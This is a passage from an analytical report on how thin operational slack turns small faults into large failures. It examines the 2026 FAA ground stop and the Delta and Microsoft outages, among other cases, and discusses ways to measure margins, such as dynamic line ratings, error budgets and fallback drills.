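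Southwest's schedule had little slack. Most large airlines fly out and back from a few hubs, so they can cancel the trips to one city without disrupting the rest, and they have spare crews at the hub. At Southwest, an aircraft and its crew often fly through a string of cities in a day. A cancellation in Denver can leave an aircraft without pilots in Phoenix and, a few hours later, another in Oakland. Southwest's own review also found that it had too little de-icing equipment and too few staff for extreme cold at important airports.

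Another weakness was the program that reassigned crews after a disruption, which could not keep up with so many cancellations at once. Employees had to match crews to aircraft by hand, often after finding out by phone where people were. Andrew Watterson, the chief operating officer, told staff that the schedulers had come close to finishing several times, but each time another disruption undid their work.

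Spare crews provide slack only if an airline can find them and send them to the right aircraft. Southwest said that it had been fully staffed for the holiday, but it could not use many pilots and flight attendants who were ready to fly because it had lost track of them.

Southwest's recovery helps separate the two weaknesses. For several days it flew only about a third of its schedule and used the time to move crews and aircraft into position. On 30 December it returned to nearly the full schedule, with the same routes and essentially the same software as before the storm. The schedule and the software could therefore each cope with ordinary trouble, but during the storm the schedule produced more reassignments than the software could handle. Either better software or a looser schedule might have contained the damage on its own, so there is no sensible way to divide the blame by percentage.

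Airlines have used optimising software to build schedules for decades, and it probably helped to tighten Southwest's. But the preference for tight schedules is older than the software. Southwest was famous for turning aircraft round in ten minutes in the early 1970s. In 2022 it needed more capable automation than it had, which counts against any simple rule that more software means less slack.

### The flight grounding of November 2026

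At about 3:30 p.m. on 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped departures across the United States for four and three-quarter hours. Its statement, published in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, describes a flood of data on the agency's telecommunications network, with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, that disrupted radar feeds and radio at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. The excess traffic came from a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites.

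L3Harris later explained more fully that two types of router were incompatible and that the recent replacement of a copper circuit with fibre had made the problem worse (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). On 1 December the head of the FAA told Congress that the cause was a new router on a flawed fibre line, according to AP's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, but the contractor puts more weight on the routers and the FAA puts more on the line. The cause may not be settled, since EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) cites an unnamed person who told The Washington Post that investigators had made no final determination.

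Faults at only two sites led to a national shutdown because the old equipment had too little capacity to handle the extra messages and nothing kept them from spreading. Afterwards the FAA switched off the broadcast function on the routers where the fault began and on about 60 similar ones, which in effect added a barrier between sites. The agency blames its ageing network. Putting off a replacement can save money, so cost pressure may have played a part, but no optimising program appears in either account.

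Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, although some were cancelled for other reasons. All of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely, because some radar and radio channels still worked. Stopping departures was expensive, but it left controllers with fewer aircraft to manage on their remaining equipment. The outage caused very large disruption but no accident, which is a reason to be careful about counting outages as evidence about accidents.

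### Delta's weight-and-balance failure

On 22 November, as the Thanksgiving rush began, Delta Air Lines lost the system that calculates each aircraft's weight and checks how it is distributed. Xinhua's *Why Delta's delays outlast the glitch* (2026) reports that about 2,000 Delta flights had been delayed by that evening. Delta linked roughly 70 per cent of the day's delays and cancellations to the fault and the rest to bad weather. CNN's *Delta Air Lines says system issue that delayed flights nationwide* (2026) reports that the airline announced the same day that it had resolved the problem. Neither article gives a root cause.

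Delta had a manual fallback that kept aircraft leaving. Ground crews counted bags by hand and wrote their own loading reports. A retired United captain compared this to working in the 1980s and added that at least it was safe. But the manual method was much slower, and about 58 per cent of departures from Atlanta ran late.

Loading calculations are a weak link in Jones and Tonetti's sense because they are a tiny part of an airline's costs, but no aircraft can leave without them. The delays continued after the system was working again. This suggests the schedule had too little spare time to absorb a morning's backlog, although weather and holiday traffic also slowed the recovery.

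### Microsoft's email outage

Microsoft's email service broke down at 16:20 UTC on 12 November and stayed impaired for just under 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft's final account, the *Post Incident Report* (2026), attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect that made gateway servers stop responding under increased load. The load was high because planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak.

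Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) summarises the company's preliminary report. The defect came with a fix that Microsoft had installed in July, and its tests had missed it because they used smaller servers. Nearly 14 per cent of capacity was out of use on the day, which the report blamed on an unrelated fault rather than maintenance. When servers froze, the automatic safety system sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then froze as well. In under two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers had stopped responding.

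A hypothetical example shows how the missing capacity could matter. Suppose 100 servers normally run at 60 per cent of capacity, the system shares traffic equally among them, and the defect freezes any server above 75 per cent. With all 100 in use, 21 would have to fail before the extra load froze the rest. With 14 already out of use, seven more failures would be enough.

Microsoft says the three conditions together were within its normal operating range and would have caused no disruption without the defect. That is probably true, but the defect had also been harmless for over three months, until the spare capacity shrank. The failure spread as far as it did because the barriers between regions did not hold and Exchange Online, the email service, could not switch to another gateway. The backlog of traffic then slowed recovery by swamping each server as soon as engineers restarted it.

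Automation's role is clearest in this case. Software moved the Teams traffic and rerouted connections away from frozen servers, and the rerouting spread the failure. This supports Sagan's warning that redundancy can do harm, because the healthy servers that acted as backups also allowed the failure to spread. But engineers scheduled the maintenance, and the company's account does not attribute the loss of capacity to a program designed to save money.

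### Whether AI links the outages

These three failures were part of a longer series. Chiacu, Alper and Stone (2026) report in *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* that disruptions hit important systems on every weekday from 12 to 17 November, including one at the US National Security Agency (NSA).

In *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, Tim Allen (2026), an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argues that the outages have a common origin in enthusiasm for AI, which has led executives into bad decisions, weakened government security and let engineers' skills decline. The article's summary more bluntly blames staff cuts and code written by language models. Allen admits to approving code without reviewing it properly, which is evidence that the habit exists, but not that it caused these outages.

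Officials say the outages are not connected. According to Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that they were not an orchestrated foreign attack, and the FBI's deputy director said there was no indication of malicious activity in any of them. This contradicts Allen less than it seems to, because he doesn't blame an attack either. Failures with no common attacker can still share an underlying pressure, and the same officials named several, including new AI capabilities, ageing equipment and more frequent upgrades.

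For the largest outages, though, the known causes do not fit Allen's explanation well. The flight grounding began with network hardware, and the FAA and L3Harris blame neither staff cuts nor AI-written code. Delta's accounts give no root cause. Microsoft's defect fits best because it was in software and the company's tests missed it. Establishing the link would require evidence that an AI tool wrote the July fix, or that job cuts removed people who would have tested it on larger servers. The dispute over Amazon's outages earlier in the year was about similar questions.

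The timing is also weak evidence. Outages sometimes cluster by chance, and after a nationwide grounding, reporters cover failures they would have ignored a month earlier.

### Rushed patching

The link through security fixes is better supported. AI models now find software flaws much faster than people did, and organisations hurry to fix them before attackers with similar tools can use them. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report in which three unnamed people say that bank executives and the NSA told Congress that rushed fixes caused the outages. The fixes reportedly overwhelmed the systems for a time. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier.

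Testing time is slack, like review time, and a heavier load uses it up. A team with 40 hours a month to test fixes would have had 14 minutes per flaw in 2025 and less than two minutes in 2026. In practice, organisations install fixes in bundles and don't test each one, but a bundle with eight times as many changes can go wrong in far more ways.

In *Trust, but prepare*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) call the disruptions the first true wave of AI's unintended consequences. They sort the causes into updates to old systems, hurried fixes and two kinds of attack, and put the flight grounding in the first group. That seems right, because L3Harris was replacing network equipment rather than fixing a flaw that AI had found. Microsoft's fix was already four months old in November, so the recent rush can't explain it, although someone may have hurried the fix in July.

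That leaves the banks and the NSA. EconoTimes' *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Clayton blamed the NSA's outage on patching, while the agency described a temporary decline in performance during scheduled maintenance. The two descriptions could refer to the same work. The evidence on the banks is still secondhand.

If the patching account is correct, AI increased the amount of work, and teams that did not grow to match it lost their slack. That would be a different route from the one in the original claim, since no program cut testing time as wasteful.

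### Answers to the four questions

In the last column, "documented" means that, according to an official or company account, software played a role in the breakdown. "Plausible" means that software could have reduced the slack, but nobody has shown that it did. "Absent" means that the available explanations don't involve optimising software or AI. None of the records shows that slack was missing because an optimiser had reduced it.

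| Record | Small trigger? | Thin slack beforehand? | Did thin slack set the size of the harm? | Link to optimising software or AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full hospitals | Yes, a few extra patients | Yes, in beds and nursing hours | Partly; the tipping point is in dispute | Plausible |
| Blackout records in general | Often | Likely at peak hours | In dispute; city sizes may explain the tail | Plausible |
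| Blackout of August 2003 | Yes, lines touching trees | Yes, in tree clearance and monitoring | Largely | Absent; the alarm software simply failed |
| French importers, 2020 | No | At some firms | Partly; firms with more stock lost less | Plausible |
| Southwest, 2022 | No | Yes, in the schedule and de-icing | Yes, together with outdated crew software | Plausible for the tight schedule |
| Flight grounding, 2026 | Yes, two network sites | Yes, in old equipment | Probably, as nothing stopped the spread | Absent |
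| Delta, 2026 | Unknown | Probably, in the holiday schedule | Partly; manual work limited the harm | Absent |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Yes, ordinary peak load | Yes, nearly 14% of capacity was out | Partly; the defect and failed barriers mattered more | Documented for automatic rerouting, absent for AI |
| NSA and banks, 2026 | Probably, routine fixes | Probably, in testing time | Unknown | Plausible; unnamed sources say AI found the flaws |

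## Measuring margins and keeping slack in place

Software can probably protect slack as well as remove it, because it can measure an operation's remaining margin, which managers have usually had to guess.

### The case for a visible boundary

Rasmussen wanted organisations to make the accident boundary visible, partly because he thought wide margins were likely to erode unpredictably under pressure. People who could see the boundary and had practised recovering near it might be safer even if they worked closer to it.

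Suppose one depot plans to finish sorting an hour before the vans leave, but nobody checks whether it does. After a year of late trucks, the margin has shrunk to fifteen minutes, and the manager still accepts extra parcels as if the full hour remained. A second depot plans for only half an hour but ends up with more slack than the first, because its software displays the remaining time all night and the manager turns trucks away when it falls below twenty minutes.

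The argument depends on the quality of the measurement and on what people can do with the result. Rasmussen wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". Dobbe lists four things that Leveson thinks anyone controlling a hazardous process needs: a goal that includes the safety limits, the power to act, feedback on the current state, and a correct model of how the process behaves. A display provides only the feedback, so a manager who sees ten minutes left still needs the authority to refuse a truck.

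### Power lines with changing limits

Power lines are a good test of the idea because engineers can calculate roughly where the boundary is. Current heats a line, and a hot line expands and sags. Utilities have traditionally given each line a static rating, a fixed limit based on cautious assumptions about the weather. A dynamic line rating recalculates the limit from current conditions, using

maximum current = √((heat lost to wind and radiation − heat gained from the sun) / resistance)

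where each quantity is the value at the line's highest safe temperature. Because of the square root, 50 per cent more net cooling allows about 22 per cent more current.

Great River Energy, a utility in Minnesota, tried this on a line with a summer rating of 142 megavolt-amperes (MVA). T&D World's *One Year Later*, which the utility wrote with its sensor supplier, reports that the line could carry 211 MVA on average in the summer of 2024. Other equipment limited the circuit to 173 MVA, so the utility could use 31 of the extra 69 MVA. On hot evenings, when demand peaked, the line's own capacity was 63 per cent above the seasonal rating.

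However, the true limit was slightly below the static rating 2 to 3 per cent of the time, usually because there was little wind. Over a year, that would be about 175 to 260 hours when an operator following the rule could have unknowingly overloaded the line. Idaho National Laboratory's *Dynamic Line Rating (DLR)* lists avoiding such overloads among the technology's benefits. The fixed rating left too much margin on most days and none on a few, much as Rasmussen's argument would suggest.

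The accident boundary can also move over decades. *Dynamic Line Ratings Counteract Transmission Investment Needs Driven by Climate Change* (2026) models the grid of western North America and finds that by mid-century, higher temperatures reduce the safe static capacity of 673 of 675 lines, by 2 per cent on average and up to 5 per cent. A utility that kept its old ratings would drift closer to the boundary without relaxing any rule. Alaska Airlines drifted in the same way when its aircraft flew more hours each month.

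A measured boundary can still be wrong. In winter 2024, a method that used only air temperature put the capacity of Great River's line 8.8 per cent below the seasonal rating, while the sensors put it 22.5 per cent above. The weather also varies along a line, and the hottest stretch sets the limit for the whole line. *Wind Variability and Its Effect on Transmission Line Capacity Estimation* (2025) explains that the wind there is often weak or blows along the line, and that wind can change considerably within minutes. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) lists cyberattacks and failed measuring equipment as further risks.

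Software may also measure the wrong margin. In the August 2003 blackout, the danger came from overgrown trees, which a weather-based rating would not have accounted for.

### Predicting when parts will fail

Predictive maintenance applies the same idea to wear. Sensors track the condition of a part, and software estimates how long it will last, so mechanics can replace it before it fails. The NTSB wanted something close to this for jackscrews after Flight 261.

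Delta Air Lines, which adopted predictive maintenance early, reported that maintenance problems caused 55 flight cancellations in 2018, down from more than 5,600 in 2010. Delta also replaced many old aircraft in those years, so predictive maintenance can't explain the whole drop. The US Government Accountability Office found in *Military Readiness* (2022) that the armed services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance after two decades of official support, and did not consistently track the results.

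One difficulty is that failures are rare. Suppose a fleet has 2,000 parts, 10 of which will fail before their next inspection. Software that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the healthy parts will raise about 109 alarms, of which 9 are genuine. Mechanics who find nothing wrong eleven times out of twelve may start to dismiss the alarms, especially when an aircraft is due to leave.

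Good predictions can also replace other slack, such as spare parts. If the depot's software gives 100 working hours' warning before a belt motor fails, the depot has about twelve nights to replace it. That is enough if a new motor arrives in a week, but not if delivery takes three weeks. If a manager has sold the spare motor because the software predicts failures so well, the depot's safety depends on how quickly the supplier delivers.

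### The law of stretched systems

Safety researcher David Woods doubts that organisations will keep a margin that technology gives them. Under pressure, they use the improvement to do more or work faster, so they end up near their limits again. Woods calls this the law of stretched systems and credits the idea to Lawrence Hirschhorn, who studied industrial work. Rasmussen's example of drivers with better brakes shows the same pattern. In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson describe a similar loop in which organisations shift investment from safety to performance as they come to feel safer.

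Utilities have mostly used dynamic ratings as the law predicts. The table combines Great River's figures with figures from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Smart Transmission Tools Modernize America's Power Grid* (2025) and Electricity Forum's *National Grid expands dynamic line ratings to unlock existing overhead T&D capacity*. Constraint costs are mainly payments to generators whose power the network can't carry.

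| Utility | Extra capacity | Reported benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Great River Energy, Minnesota | 49% in summer, 22% usable | $3.2 million of congestion charges avoided over five years, a forecast |
| Oncor, Texas | 6–14% | Less need to build |
| PPL, Pennsylvania | Not stated | A $12 million line upgrade avoided, and congestion costs cut by over $64 million |
| National Grid, England and Wales | 8% on average | £21 million of constraint costs avoided, 2021–2026 |

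Great River also mentions greater resilience but doesn't quantify it. The software company OATI has asked for federal money to deploy dynamic ratings, regional coordination and AI-assisted dispatch, which it says could provide up to 20 per cent more bulk capacity (Martucci, 2026, *Software-based initiative could unlock up to 20% more bulk capacity*). Magruder (2026), writing for an industry coalition in *Looking beyond peak*, calls the grid's present level of utilisation an opportunity to free capacity and make power more affordable. Data centres are among the new customers waiting for that capacity. The Department of Energy expects their share of American electricity use to rise from 4.4 per cent in 2023 to as much as 12 per cent in 2028.

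Dynamic ratings let operators use the margin, which makes unnoticed overloads rarer but the worst one larger. Suppose the wind drops and the true limit of Great River's line falls to 135 MVA. Under the static rating, a fully loaded line would be carrying 142 MVA, or 5 per cent too much, and nobody would know. With dynamic ratings it might be carrying 173 MVA. The software would report the change and operators would have to move 38 MVA elsewhere within minutes, which they can normally do. But if the sensors or the software failed at that moment, the overload would be 28 per cent. *Unlocking Transmission Flexibility under Uncertainty* (2025) warns that dynamic ratings also add uncertainty when operators schedule power in advance for a grid under stress.

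Dynamic ratings can still be a sound choice, because the new demand would exist without them, and a utility that couldn't use its existing lines more fully might overload other equipment or cut customers off. A utility could also use only part of the added capacity. If Great River raised its limit by 20 MVA instead of 31, it would still get about two-thirds of the benefit on an average day and would have a smaller correction to make when the wind drops.

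*AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026) tests the law in an office. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye studied an American technology company with about 200 employees for eight months. They reported that staff used AI to work faster and take on a wider range of tasks, and that staff worked for more of the day, often without being asked. The study had no comparison group, and one enthusiastic company may not be typical.

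In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Eleanor Dillon and colleagues report a six-month randomised experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 firms. In the second half of the experiment, people who used the AI tool spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in the amount or type of work these people did. The workers therefore kept some of the time they saved, contrary to the law's prediction. But the tool went to randomly chosen individuals, so their managers had little reason to raise everybody's targets. The law is mainly about what happens after targets change, and six months may be too short to see that.

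### When a backup adds risk

If measurement alone doesn't preserve a margin, adding spare parts and people may not either. Scott Sagan's paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), on guarding nuclear sites, gives three reasons: the additions can themselves cause an accident, people can leave the work to one another, and managers can take more risk because they feel protected.

The Fermi reactor near Detroit partly melted down in 1966 after a metal plate added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant. A rough calculation shows how extra parts can do harm. Suppose each part has a 1 in 100 chance of stopping, which matters only if all of them stop, and a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing in a way that disables the whole system.

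| Parts | Chance that all stop | Chance that one disables the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05% | 1.05% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

The second part reduces the danger by about nine-tenths, and the third increases it. So Sagan's argument is a reason to limit the number of backups, but seldom a reason to have none. Whether the depot was right to sell its second scanner depends on how likely the idle scanner was to cause trouble of its own, and the chance was probably low.

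Shared responsibility can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If one reviewer misses 20 per cent of faults, two working independently should miss 4 per cent. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and misses 45 per cent, together they miss about 20 per cent, the same as one reviewer working alone. Amazon's two-person rule for changes to its critical systems would then add cost and delay without catching more faults.

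Marais and Leveson describe a US Air Force system with two relief valves. The operator was supposed to open the second if the first one stuck. One day the first valve stayed shut, but its indicator lights came on because engineers had wired them to show power at the valve rather than its position. The operator left the second valve closed, and the system exploded. Marais and Leveson add that the backup had made the engineers confident enough not to examine the wiring.

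### Required reserves in power systems

Some industries protect slack with rules. In North America, a body called NERC writes the power grid's reliability standards, and federal regulators approve them. The standards require each area to hold enough quick reserve to cover the largest single loss it is likely to have, such as the failure of its biggest power station. After a large loss, the area has 15 minutes to restore the balance between supply and demand, and then 90 minutes to rebuild the reserve.

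The cost is easy to calculate because operators pay generators to stay on standby. An area that holds 1,200 megawatts in reserve at an average price of $10 per megawatt per hour would spend about $105 million a year. Customers share the bill, and no utility in the area can undercut its neighbours by holding no reserve. The rule is also unusually easy to check, because grid records show whether the system recovered in time after each sudden loss of a large power station.

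Auditors check the reserve requirement as a number, so cost pressure tends to reduce protections that the number doesn't measure. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, so many power stations and gas supplies failed together that the grid operator had to cut off as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand. The reserve was sized for one large failure and could not cover hundreds with the same cause. Federal investigators had recommended that owners protect their plants against the cold after a similar freeze in 2011, but there was no binding national standard until after the 2021 freeze.

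### Minimum staffing and rest

Legislators or regulators usually set staffing rules, and employers pay for them. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland began to require one nurse for every four patients during the day on certain wards. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation* (Matthew McHugh and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 hospitals covered by the law with 28 that were not. The odds of death within 30 days fell by 11 per cent at the covered hospitals and did not change significantly at the others. McHugh and colleagues estimate that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost. The state chose which hospitals to include, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the study is still some of the best evidence that a rule protecting slack can pay for itself.

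Such rules face strong resistance when the cost falls on an industry with thin profits. In 2024 the US government set minimum nursing hours for nursing homes, at an estimated cost of $43 billion over ten years. A court struck down the main requirements in 2025, Congress postponed enforcement until 2034, and the government repealed them that December. Regulators also exempt some companies from the start. Since 2014, American passenger airlines have had to give pilots ten hours of rest before duty, with a chance to sleep for eight of them. The FAA exempted cargo airlines because it judged that the costs would exceed the benefits.

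Rostering software is good at enforcing a minimum because it can block illegal shifts and keeps a record of every shift. It also tends to plan for exactly the minimum. Suppose a ward must have five nurses and each has a 5 per cent chance of calling in sick. A roster of five will fall short on 23 per cent of shifts, and a roster of six on about 3 per cent. A legal minimum is the level below which care is considered unsafe, so a hospital that rosters to it has no staff slack. To protect slack, the rule would have to require a reserve above the minimum.

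### Error budgets

Software companies often set their own limits. In *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Betsy Beyer and colleagues at Google describe how product managers set a target for how often a service must work and treat the permitted failures as a budget. A target of 99.9 per cent allows about 43 minutes of failure in 30 days. Developers can release changes while some of the budget remains. When it runs out, they stop releasing new features until the service is reliable enough again.

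The direct drawback is the delay to new features. Monitoring is automatic, so developers and operators don't have to argue about whether the service is in trouble. This is a practical version of Rasmussen's visible boundary, although the target is a marginal boundary that managers chose, like Krasnovsky's retry limit. Managers can loosen it after a difficult quarter, grant an exception for an important launch, or decide that a particular outage doesn't count.

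An error budget also measures only the total amount of failure. Forty minutes of failure could be hundreds of brief faults or one complete outage, and a team that has had a quiet month may feel entitled to take a large risk. A company worried about rare, very large failures would need a separate limit on how many customers one change can affect, which it can get by releasing each change to a few machines first.

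Google found that too much reliability could also be dangerous. One of its internal services, Chubby, failed so rarely that other teams built products that could not work without it. Its operators began to shut it down on purpose in any quarter when it had done much better than its reliability target. These shutdowns used downtime that the target still allowed, and tested whether other teams had enough slack to cope with an outage, so that those teams would find their dependence on Chubby early.

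### Practice without the automation

Keeping people able to work without the software is the protection operators most often have to arrange themselves. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, cites the case of COBOL, an old programming language that still runs many government systems. Few people learned it because it seemed obsolete, so when 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment payments going.

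Price adds that a forecast of automation can do this damage even if it is wrong, because students avoid a profession that seems about to disappear and employers stop training people for it, which leads to a shortage. He wants state and federal governments to pay for training and skill retention in essential occupations, as a kind of reserve force. That would spread the cost, which otherwise falls on any employer willing to train people it doesn't need today.

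Surveys suggest that many industrial operators have a plan for working through a cyberattack, but that far fewer could keep manual operations going for long. According to the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, 56 per cent of organisations in its 2023 survey had a documented plan, tested in an exercise, for running industrial systems in a reduced or manual way during a cyberattack. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, reports that in another SANS survey only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours.

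Recovery often takes much longer than that. The institute's 2025 survey found that organisations detected nearly half of incidents within 24 hours but took more than a month to fix almost a fifth, according to Hoffman. Many of those incidents would not have required manual work throughout, so the figures don't mean that most operators would have stopped. But they suggest that a two-hour drill is a poor test of fallback capacity. People can count bags by hand for a shift, as Delta's crews did, but doing it for three weeks needs relief staff, paper forms and money for overtime.

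A manager can easily weaken a drill without cancelling it, by announcing the date in advance, choosing a quiet night, letting the most experienced staff take part, or leaving a few screens on. An auditor who checks only whether the drill took place will not notice. A better record would include how much work people completed, how long they took to start, and which tasks they could not do at all.

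### The Carnegie proposals for critical infrastructure

In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton and colleagues apply established methods for reducing the risks of new technology to the use of AI in power, water, transport and communications. They mainly advise governments and businesses to build in resilience now, because changing course will become difficult and extremely expensive once operators depend on AI. They argue that AI investment has enough momentum to absorb the added cost. Their recommendations address companies and every branch of federal and state government.

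They compare the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since, and adding security afterwards was harder than including it from the start would have been. The same reasoning applies to slack, since a depot can keep its manual procedures with little effort while the people who wrote them still work there.

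Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI helps to run the grid, and data centres need the grid for power and the telecoms network to send their results. A fallback that relies on the same electricity or cloud provider as the main system would be unavailable when operators needed it. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky, one of Pendleton's co-authors, recommends mapping the systems that AI relies on, strengthening them, and stress-testing them so that one failure does not spread.

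Two proposals address how much automation to allow and how much service to protect. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI trained on ordinary uncertainty copes badly with cascading failures. They propose limits on what it may do alone and four kinds of human oversight, depending on the task's complexity, its risk and the potential severity of the consequences. PCAST, a council of scientists that advised the US president, recommended that each essential service have a "minimum viable delivery" objective, the amount that must continue in a crisis. For the depot, this might be only the medicines, which three people could sort by hand. An operator who sets this objective in advance knows how much fallback capacity to pay for.

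It is uncertain whether governments will adopt any of these proposals. Reserve rules have lasted best where every firm must follow them and a regulator can check compliance against a number, and few of these proposals have both features yet. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report that drew on roundtables with nearly 70 people, makes 18 recommendations of its own to Congress and the administration.

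### What an operator could track

An operator can start measuring margins before a rule requires it. Some of the measures below have been tested much more thoroughly than others.

| Measure | What to record | Does it predict trouble? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | Share of capacity in use each hour, not the monthly average | Reliably for delays; less certain for deaths in full hospitals |
| Staffing shortfall | Hours below target on each shift | Yes, for deaths at the American hospital that Needleman and colleagues studied |
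| Recovery time | How long each backlog takes to clear | Yes in models and laboratory experiments; little evidence from real operations |
| Buffer use | Share of the buffer used, including on days when everything left on time | It should, according to the delay model, but field tests are lacking |
| Fallback performance | Output in an unannounced drill | Untested against later breakdowns |
| Overridden warnings | Each dismissed alert, the reason and what happened next | Not by their number alone |

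Recovery time may be the most useful of these for an automated operation, because the software can measure it after every minor stoppage. For a steady flow of work,

recovery time = length of stoppage × arrivals / (capacity − arrivals)

At the depot, whose belt can sort 1,200 parcels an hour, a five-minute jam gives these results:

| Parcels arriving per hour | Utilisation | Time to clear the backlog |
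|---|---|---|
| 900 | 75% | 15 minutes |
| 1,050 | 88% | 35 minutes |
| 1,150 | 96% | 1 hour 55 minutes |

A manager who made a weekly plot of how long the backlog took to clear would see the margin shrinking long before a van left late. The plot would also show the effect of a worn belt, because the backlog would take longer to clear even if arrivals had not changed.

There is some evidence that large systems also recover more slowly before they fail. Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez, Paul Hines and Christopher Danforth (2012), in *Predicting Critical Transitions From Time Series Synchrophasor Data*, found signs of this in measurements from the western North American grid in the minutes before it broke apart on 10 August 1996. They chose a day when they knew the grid had failed, so the signal might be just as common on days without a failure. A sudden failure, such as one caused by a hidden software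 defect, might give no such warning.

Counts of overridden warnings are the hardest to interpret. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of hospital prescribing software in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so a high override rate can mean that the doctors are careless or that the alerts are poor. A sudden change in the rate at one site would be more informative than the rate itself, if the software and the kind of work had stayed the same.

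Any measure that relies on honest reporting also depends on what happens to people after they report. Marais and Leveson note that when the FAA gave pilots immunity for reporting near-collisions, the number of reports tripled, and when it withdrew the immunity, reports fell to about a sixth. A manager looking only at the total would have thought flying had become safer. Software avoids part of this problem because it can log a stoppage without relying on staff to report it, but staff who expect a penalty can still mark an empty bed as unavailable or clear an alarm before it registers.
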